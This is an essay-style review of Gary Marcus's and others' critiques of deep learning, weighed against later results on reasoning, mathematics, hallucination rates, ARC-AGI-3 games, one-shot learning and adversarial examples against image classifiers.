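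Marcus's best evidence came from DeepMind's Go programs. In 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo Zero had mastered Go without human knowledge. Marcus pointed out that its programmers had built in the rules, the layout of the board, convolution and a search through possible sequences of moves. He also quoted LeCun, who had written in his 1989 work on convolution that networks generalise better with more built-in knowledge. The criticism was fair, but it supports only a modest amount of built-in structure. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero learned the effects of moves for itself and still matched its predecessor at Go, chess and shogi, although it kept the search.

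Bengio was closer to Marcus. When they debated in Montreal in December 2019, they found common ground on hybrid systems, which join neural networks to other methods, and differed more over terminology and history, according to Smith (2020), in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, argue that more data and computing power are "important but insufficient". Instead of a separate rule system, they want networks designed to prefer solutions in which knowledge comes in small reusable pieces, each describing a cause that stays the same when circumstances change. They admit that how to combine these preferences in one system is largely an open question.

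In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus predicted that unless AI systems reasoned over detailed, structured models of the world, drawing on substantial knowledge, they would "forever resemble GPT-2", OpenAI's 2019 language model. He had given GPT-2 a puzzle about six frogs on a log, where two leave and three join, and it answered seventeen. When he told it he had left his clothes at the dry cleaner's and asked where they were, it answered "at my mom's house". He wanted designers to supply symbol manipulation, large stores of abstract knowledge, and methods for reasoning over them.

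Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, had argued the opposite in 2019 in *The Bitter Lesson*. He said that over 70 years, general methods that exploit computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Marcus answered that Sutton's examples, such as games and speech recognition, were closed problems, unlike common sense.

That answer looks much weaker now, because later language models, which are larger relatives of GPT-2 with further training, handle the frog and dry cleaner examples easily. They may do so because they learned something like the internal models Marcus asked for. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They could then read the position of the pieces from the network's internal numbers,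 and when they altered those numbers, the network chose moves that fit the altered position. If large models do the same for the everyday world, Marcus was partly right that internal models were needed, but wrong that people would have to design them.

By the time Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus in March 2022, the argument had narrowed. He wrote that deep learning worked best when rough results were good enough. Jacob Browning and LeCun replied that summer in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*. They agreed that human-like AI had to manipulate symbols, and said the dispute was over whether a network could learn to do this from experience or needed the machinery for it built in from the start.

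ChatGPT came out eight months after Marcus's essay and made the essay's title look poorly timed. In early 2025, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus conceded that he had not anticipated how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, would work. He thought most of his other predictions had been right, including that AI systems would still have trouble with reasoning and make up facts.

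### Causes and abstract ideas

The claim about causes is the hardest of the five to judge. Goyal and Bengio explain what is at stake with two equations. Einstein's $E = mc^2$ holds whatever else changes in the world. A formula that says an economy grows 5% a year,

$$\text{GDP}_t = 1.05 \times \text{GDP}_{t-1} + \text{noise}$$

may fit a country's past perfectly and fail as soon as someone changes its policies. Knowing a cause means knowing what will happen after such an intervention, and a network that learns only from records of the past may pick up the wrong kind of formula.

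Two 2023 studies of causal reasoning in language models got different results. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of quantities, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which causes the other. It was right 97% of the time, but people have written down most of those answers somewhere, and the model could have read them. Zhijing Jin and colleagues removed that help in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* by replacing the real quantities with letters. They stated which were correlated and asked whether a causal conclusion followed. The 17 models they tested did little better than chance.

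Both studies are old, and neither covers newer models trained to reason at length. Today's coding agents provide a different kind of evidence, because they can intervene in Goyal and Bengio's sense. An agent can test whether a line of code causes a fault by changing the line and running the program again. Marcus's own example is no longer much of a challenge, since medical texts state which diseases cause which symptoms. Language models seem to represent many causes, but it is less clear how well they discover unfamiliar ones.

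Language models can handle abstract ideas such as "sibling." In 2018 Marcus invented the word "schmister" for a sister aged between 10 and 21 and said that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from such a definition. A language model can now read the definition and apply it at once.

"Identical to" turned out to be a better example. If A is identical to B, then B is identical to A. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that language models often learn such facts in one direction only. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. It had no such difficulty when the fact was in its prompt, so the models could apply the rule, but training did not apply it to the facts stored in their weights.

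Apple researchers started the best-known recent dispute over abstract rules with *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Parshin Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles that they could make steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. To move $n$ discs, the player moves the top $n-1$ out of the way, moves the largest and puts the others back on top, so the number of moves is

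$$T(n) = 2T(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

Solving the puzzle takes 31 moves with five discs and 1,023 with ten. The models did well with few discs but failed completely as the number rose, even when the researchers gave them the procedure. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus concluded that language models were "no substitute for good well-specified conventional algorithms".

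Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the longest answers ran into limits on how much a model could write, and that some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, the models produced one. These objections explain some of the failures but not all. One model could solve a five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a river crossing that takes only 11. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the hardest levels, even though they had plenty of room left. The evidence suggests that the models of early 2025 could often state a general rule but, like people and unlike pocket calculators, could not reliably carry it out hundreds of times in a row.

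### Logical inference

Of Marcus's claims, the one about inference has held up least well, and the clearest evidence comes from mathematics. In *Math is hard* (October 2023), he discussed a network that still got many long multiplications wrong after training on 50 million arithmetic examples. He said that such models did not truly understand multiplication, however much data they trained on.

*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the best model could solve six or seven of the ten research-level problems in a test called First Proof. In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems. One was the first example of a "non-sofic" group. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had understood the existence of such groups to be among the most important open questions in group theory. *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026)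 adds that the models can prove difficult statements as well as find counterexamples. Gowers did not think they surpassed people at every part of mathematics, because systems that fast would then have produced a flood of results. OpenAI released hundreds more results in October, which weakens that argument.

Critics can still ask how much of the reasoning the networks did. Many of these proofs use Lean, a program that works purely by manipulating symbols and accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. A model can use Lean's rejections to revise a step and try again. But Lean doesn't identify which definitions or intermediate results might lead to a proof of a famous conjecture, so something else has to propose them.

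Credit is harder to divide for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician with expertise in AI, announced the proof on 20 November 2026 after months of work with Anthropic's Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called it "truly, genuinely amazing". He also stressed how much Alpöge had guided the work, and how much it owed to Lean and to mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had already written in Lean. The proof is 250,000 pages long, so confidence in it depends on Lean's proof checker.

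The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved kind of transformation, on a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. An internal Anthropic model found a counterexample, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). Anthropic posted the five-page answer on 2 December. Its researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed proof checkers. A trained network had found a chain of inferences that had eluded mathematicians for decades, and since people could follow the argument themselves, the credit for the reasoning can't go mainly to the proof checker Lean.

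Marcus now objects mainly to what people conclude from such results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), he wrote that the October system could be a real step towards AGI, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever". OpenAI had published too little about its methods for anyone to tell. He is right that mathematics is unusually favourable, because a computer can check a proof, so developers can automatically reward a model for correct ones. Nobody can check a business plan or a diagnosis that way. But he is now questioning how far the ability extends, whereas in 2012 he doubted there was any obvious way to get it.

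### Knowledge that people can trust

Language models have learned far more about objects and their uses than anyone managed to write down as rules. Any current model can answer whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. In 2018 Marcus listed this among questions that, as far as he knew, nobody had even tried to answer with deep learning.

He was more successful in predicting that the answers would be hard to trust. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them difficult factual questions and allows them to decline. Its "hallucination rate" ignores the questions a model gets right:

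$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{questions declined}}$$

In November 2026, the firm reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. At that rate, if the model got 60 out of 100 questions right, it would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and decline about 16. In October, the firm had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

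These numbers support Marcus on reliability, since two of the leading models still guess at least half the time when they lack the answer. They give less support to his explanation that models guess because they have no symbolic database of facts. If that were the cause, all four models should guess about equally often. The large gap between them suggests that guessing depends heavily on how developers train a model and whether they reward it for answering "I don't know".

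### Are today's systems hybrids?

Marcus's fifth claim was that the strongest systems combine many techniques. Today's leading models write and run programs, search the web and use proof checkers. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus wrote that with such models OpenAI and xAI had, without admitting it, vindicated the hybrid approach he had long recommended, also called neurosymbolic AI.

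Others say that a network with tools is still just a network. In a Hacker News thread about the essay, one commenter wrote, "I don't consider myself to be symbolic, even though I also use python". Another accused Marcus of first claiming that language models were the wrong approach, then retreating to a much weaker claim. That accusation is somewhat unfair, because he had described deep learning as one element in an ensemble since 2012.

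Researchers who dislike hybrids usually object to a more specific design. LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, and Sutton told Nature that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", as Scientific American reports. Neither remark is an argument against letting a network run a program. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) still consider hybrids the most promising way to combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning.

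Marcus's 2012 essay, read literally, was right on this point, because the strongest systems do combine a network with symbolic tools. But in 2018 he also said he expected deep learning to handle much of perception, such as recognising syllables and objects, and symbol manipulation to play a vital part in reasoning about abstract knowledge. In current systems the network does much of that reasoning too. It learned in training to choose what to try, write the program or proof, and interpret the result. The symbolic tools mostly do exact calculation and checking.

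## Did the networks' errors and slow learning show a lack of understanding?

Many researchers with no particular attachment to symbolic AI agreed with Marcus that deep networks lacked something basic. The networks of the 2010s needed far more practice than people do, and a change to an image too small for a person to see could make them mistake one object for another. These researchers took both as signs that the networks did not understand what they were looking at.

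### Recognising patterns and building models

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues made the fullest case about slow learning. They distinguished recognising patterns from building models. A pattern recogniser finds regularities that let it choose the right label or action for an input. A model builder works out what is there, how it behaves and what causes what, and can then explain what it sees, imagine alternatives and plan.

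One of their examples was a tower of wooden blocks. A person can say whether it will fall, and what would happen if someone glued two blocks together or replaced a few with lead. A Facebook network called PhysNet learned to judge whether towers of two to four blocks would fall, and it did as well as people on photographs of real towers. But it needed at least 100,000 training scenes and learned to make only that one judgement.

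They named several ingredients that they thought human-like learning needed:

- Intuitive physics, such as the expectation, present by about two months of age, that objects persist and don't pass through each other.
- Intuitive psychology, or the expectation that people and animals have goals and pursue them efficiently.
- Causal models, which describe how the things a learner observes came about.
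- Compositionality, which means building new ideas out of familiar parts.
- Learning to learn, so that experience with earlier tasks makes a new one quicker.

The group took no position on whether children are born with the first two or learn them very early. They said they wanted to build on the successes of neural networks, and that future networks might have all of these abilities, whether designers built them in or the networks learned them. They were criticizing the networks of 2016, which they tested against people on two problems.

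### Learning a letter from one example

The Characters Challenge concerns handwriting. The standard collection of handwritten digits has 6,000 training images of each digit, and the best networks got only 0.2% of test images wrong. But a person can learn an unfamiliar letter from one example, then recognise it in someone else's handwriting, draw it, split it into strokes and invent new letters in the same style.

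Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum had released a test of these abilities in 2015, using Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. In the recognition task, the learner sees one new letter and must find it among 20 from the same alphabet. They also built a program, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), that describes each letter as a short sequence of pen strokes and searches for the sequence most likely to have produced the image. BPL made about as few errors as people did.

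Networks caught up at recognition, but only with a generous head start. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, retested one of the best network methods, first letting it practise on 30 other alphabets and then on only five, which is closer to most people's experience. Polis and Ilin (2021), in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, later built a network that uses attention to match the parts of two letters. These are the error rates without any artificially enlarged training data:

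| Learner | Practice on 30 alphabets | Practice on 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | At most 4.5% (no practice given) | – |
| BPL, 2015 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Standard network, 2019 | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| Polis and Ilin's network, 2021 | 2.5% | 21% |

The human error rate is probably overstated, because the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate. The 2021 network made no errors when it could use the fact that each of the 20 test images showed a different letter. With little training, though, it did much worse than BPL, whose designers had built in the knowledge that letters consist of strokes.

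Recognition was also only one of five tasks, and as of 2019 no new system had attempted all five. Lake and colleagues doubted that letters drawn by networks would pass for human ones. In their own tests, judges could tell BPL's copies from people's only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Frostbite

The other challenge was Frostbite, one of the Atari games that DeepMind's 2015 program played badly. The player builds an igloo by jumping on moving ice floes, avoids the water and the bears, and has to get inside before time runs out. The program trained on 924 hours of play but reached less than 10% of the score of the professional tester it was compared with, who had played for about two hours.

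Improved versions reached 83% and 96% within a year or so, but they still learned slowly. One was below 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play, and at 46% after 231 hours. Two of the authors tried the game. They watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube, and within 15 to 20 minutes of practice they scored 7,810 and 6,710 points, above the tester's average of 4,335. This was an informal experiment on two people who knew what they hoped to show, but nobody seriously doubts that people learn such games quickly.

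Lake and colleagues put more weight on what people could do once they had learned a game. Someone who understands Frostbite can try for the lowest possible score, touch every floe exactly once, or beat a friend by only a little. DeepMind's network would have needed retraining for each of these goals, and even for a change in the colour of the objects.

But an adult doesn't start from nothing. Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a simple platform game. When they redrew the ladders, spikes and other objects to look unfamiliar, the time people needed to finish rose from about two minutes to about twenty. A good part of the human advantage therefore came from knowledge gained outside the game, which DeepMind's program had no chance to acquire. This supports the list of ingredients, but also suggests a network with enough earlier experience might close much of the gap.

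Later Atari programs closed some of the gap even without outside experience. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, which played each of 26 games for two hours and got a median score slightly above the human tester's. It learned a model of how each game responds to moves and used it to plan, much as the 2016 paper recommended. Two years later Max Schwarzer and colleagues got similar results with BBF, which did no planning and instead used a bigger network, trained much more intensively on the same two hours of play. Frostbite stayed difficult, with EfficientZero scoring only about 300 points and BBF about 2,400.

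### New combinations of familiar words

Compositionality is easiest to test with language. In 2018 Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The training data included thousands of commands with other verbs, but "jump" only on its own. They then tested the networks on longer commands with "jump", such as "jump twice", and the networks got about 1% right. A child who knows "twice" and learns "jump" can follow "jump twice".

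In 2023 the same two researchers reported a network that did about as well as people on a related test. They showed 25 people a few made-up words and phrases, each paired with a row of coloured circles, and asked them to interpret new phrases. For example, a participant might have to work out that one word meant a red circle and another meant "three times", then combine them. People got about 81% right, and the network, a small transformer, got about 82%. GPT-4, then the strongest language model available, got 58% at best.

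The transformer had an ordinary design, with no rules for combining symbols. Lake and Baroni instead changed its training, using a different made-up language for every exercise. Memorising word meanings was therefore useless, and the network learned to work them out from the examples it was given. The result weakens the claim that networks cannot generalise in this way, although the skill was narrow. On a version of the "jump" test, the network failed completely when the right answers were longer than any it had trained on.

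### Unfamiliar games in 2026

The closest thing to Frostbite today is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize foundation released in March 2026. François Chollet, who designed the series, defines intelligence as how efficiently someone picks up new skills. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of possible actions, but gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, says players need only a basic grasp of geometry and physics, and the ideas that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. This knowledge overlaps heavily with the intuitive physics and psychology that Lake and colleagues described.

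The score compares the number of moves a player makes on a level, $a$, with the number a typical successful person needed on a first attempt, $h$:

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A player who needs twice as many moves as the person scores 25%, and one who needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. The official tests stop a model once it has made five times as many moves as the person.

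When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.5%, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Scores were low partly because the standard test lets a model carry forward only whatever notes it writes, so it loses the rest of its reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model scored three times as high when it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed it when it grew too long. This seems a fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

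ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September) reports results for both setups. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) does the same for newer models. The July figure and the kept-reasoning figure for Claude Fable 5.2 come from ARC Prize's results table.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard test | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
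| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

A score of 100% is above typical human performance. When ARC Prize says that humans score 100%, as it often does, it means that at least two people finished each game. In the data behind its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the 25 public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels of the private games, which are harder. The score doesn't count how much a player thinks between moves, which gave Astra an advantage. Its best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games.

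GPT-6 Astra's play resembles what Lake and colleagues called model building. It wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules, in a shorthand it made up, and used them to keep track of the game and plan. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that makes older models do this more strictly. The model writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and plans inside it. Two Claude models reached 99% on the public games this way, though ARC Prize does not accept public games as a measure of progress because developers can prepare for them.

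Developers may have prepared for the private games too, by training models on large numbers of similar puzzles. ARC Prize thinks this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although nothing in the prompt mentioned it. A jump from 8% to nearly 100% in two months could partly reflect this kind of training. But the private games are designed to differ from the public ones, so a model still has to work out the rules of each game as it plays.

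A language model can learn a new game in a few dozen moves, without any further change to its weights, but only after long training on text. That training is learning to learn on an enormous scale. Lake and colleagues were right that slow learning in 2015 showed the networks of the time lacked something people have, but it was poor evidence that networks could never acquire it.

### How a panda became a gibbon

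The other evidence of poor understanding came from deliberate attempts to fool image classifiers. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a network mislabel almost any picture by changing the pixels so slightly that people saw no difference. These altered pictures, called adversarial examples, often fooled other networks too, including ones trained on different images, so the fault was not specific to one network.

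The most famous case comes from a 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy. GoogLeNet, that year's ImageNet winner, labelled a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers changed each pixel by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, the network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

Backpropagation makes such changes easy to find. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, uses backpropagation to compute how the error depends on each pixel, and moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the error.

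Goodfellow and his colleagues explained why this works with simple arithmetic. Suppose a unit has $n$ inputs, and an attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowers every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. All the small effects then push the unit's weighted sum in the same direction. If the weights have an average size of $m$, the sum changes by

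$$\varepsilon m n = 0.01 \times 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 1$$

for a change of 0.01 in each of 1,000 inputs. That can be enough to change the answer, though no single input has moved noticeably. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or 0.03, which is why ordinary noise does little harm. A colour photograph at the size these networks use has about 150,000 inputs, so an attacker has plenty to work with.

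Goodfellow's explanation was surprising because many researchers had blamed the errors on the complexity of deep networks. He argued that the networks were too simple, because the functions that make them easy to train also make them behave almost like one big weighted sum.

In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune started with meaningless images and repeatedly kept the random changes that raised a network's confidence in some label. This produced patterns that no person would recognise, but that the network labelled as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. It labelled one that looked like television static as a lion, and a pattern of yellow and black stripes as a school bus.

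Part of the explanation is that these classifiers must choose among 1,000 labels and cannot answer "none of these". They learn features that separate a school bus from the other 999 categories, such as stripes, rather than what a whole school bus looks like.

### Does a system that is easy to fool lack understanding?

People make systematic visual mistakes too, and nobody concludes from an optical illusion that the viewer doesn't understand lines or colours. This is a problem for the doubters' argument that anyone who knew what a panda was would still recognise it after an invisible change.

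Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found in 2018 that some adversarial examples also mislead people. They altered pictures to fool ten networks at once, then showed the pictures to volunteers for about a fifteenth of a second. The volunteers made more mistakes than they did on unaltered pictures and tended to pick the label the changes were designed to produce. But the effect was modest, and the changes were much larger than those in the panda picture. People can usually correct themselves if they look longer, whereas a standard classifier gives the same wrong answer every time.

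In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered a different explanation, that networks rely on real patterns that people don't notice. They altered ordinary photographs slightly so that a network would mislabel them, then recorded the wrong labels as the right ones. To a person, the resulting training set was nonsense, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as frogs. A new network trained only on this set still labelled about 63% of normal test photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten categories. The invisible changes must therefore have contained information that helps to tell cats from dogs.

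If that is right, the classifiers had learned real patterns in photographs, but not the human concept of a cat. Their training did not favor ears and whiskers over faint textures that predicted the label equally well. Robert Geirhos and colleagues found a similar preference for texture in visibly odd pictures. When shown a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, standard ImageNet networks tended to answer "elephant", while people nearly always answered "cat". On pictures like this, people chose the label that matched the shape about 96% of the time, compared with about 22% for a typical network.

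Adversarial examples are thus good evidence that a classifier does not see as people do, and that its confidence is a poor guide on unusual inputs. They are weaker evidence about understanding in general, and they give little indication of whether the problem comes from deep learning or from training a network only to sort photographs. The preference for texture, at least, did not last. In 2023 Google reported that a vision network with 22 billion weights, trained on a far larger collection of images, relied on shape 87% of the time.

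### Have researchers fixed the problem?

Hinton hoped to fix the problem by changing the networks' design. He thought that convolutional networks threw away too much information about where things are. In 2017 he and two colleagues introduced a working version of what he called capsules, groups of units that each represent a part of an object together with its position and angle. The capsules for an eye and a mouth each predict where the whole face should be, and the network recognises a face only if the predictions agree. A later version resisted simple attacks better than an ordinary convolutional network, but other researchers soon found ways to fool it, and capsules never became practical for large images.

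Training on adversarial examples with their correct labels has worked better. Goodfellow's team used it to cut a network's error on altered handwritten digits from 89% to 18%. Many other defences only seemed to work. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent ones and found that seven mainly made it harder for an attacker to calculate how to change the pixels. They got around six of these completely and the seventh in part.

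In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues measured how vulnerable networks still were to adversarial examples, using a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. Their best network, trained on such examples, classified 94% of ordinary pictures correctly, but only 74% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to about 3% of its range. In 2025 the leading entry on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, was only slightly better, at about 75%. These results are much better than those of 2013, when such an attack could fool networks almost every time, but they are still poor for a task that looks easy.

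Bartoldson's team estimated that the score would level off at around 90% even with far more training. They then showed people the altered pictures that had fooled their network, and estimated that people would also level off near 90%. Some attacks had changed these tiny pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted.
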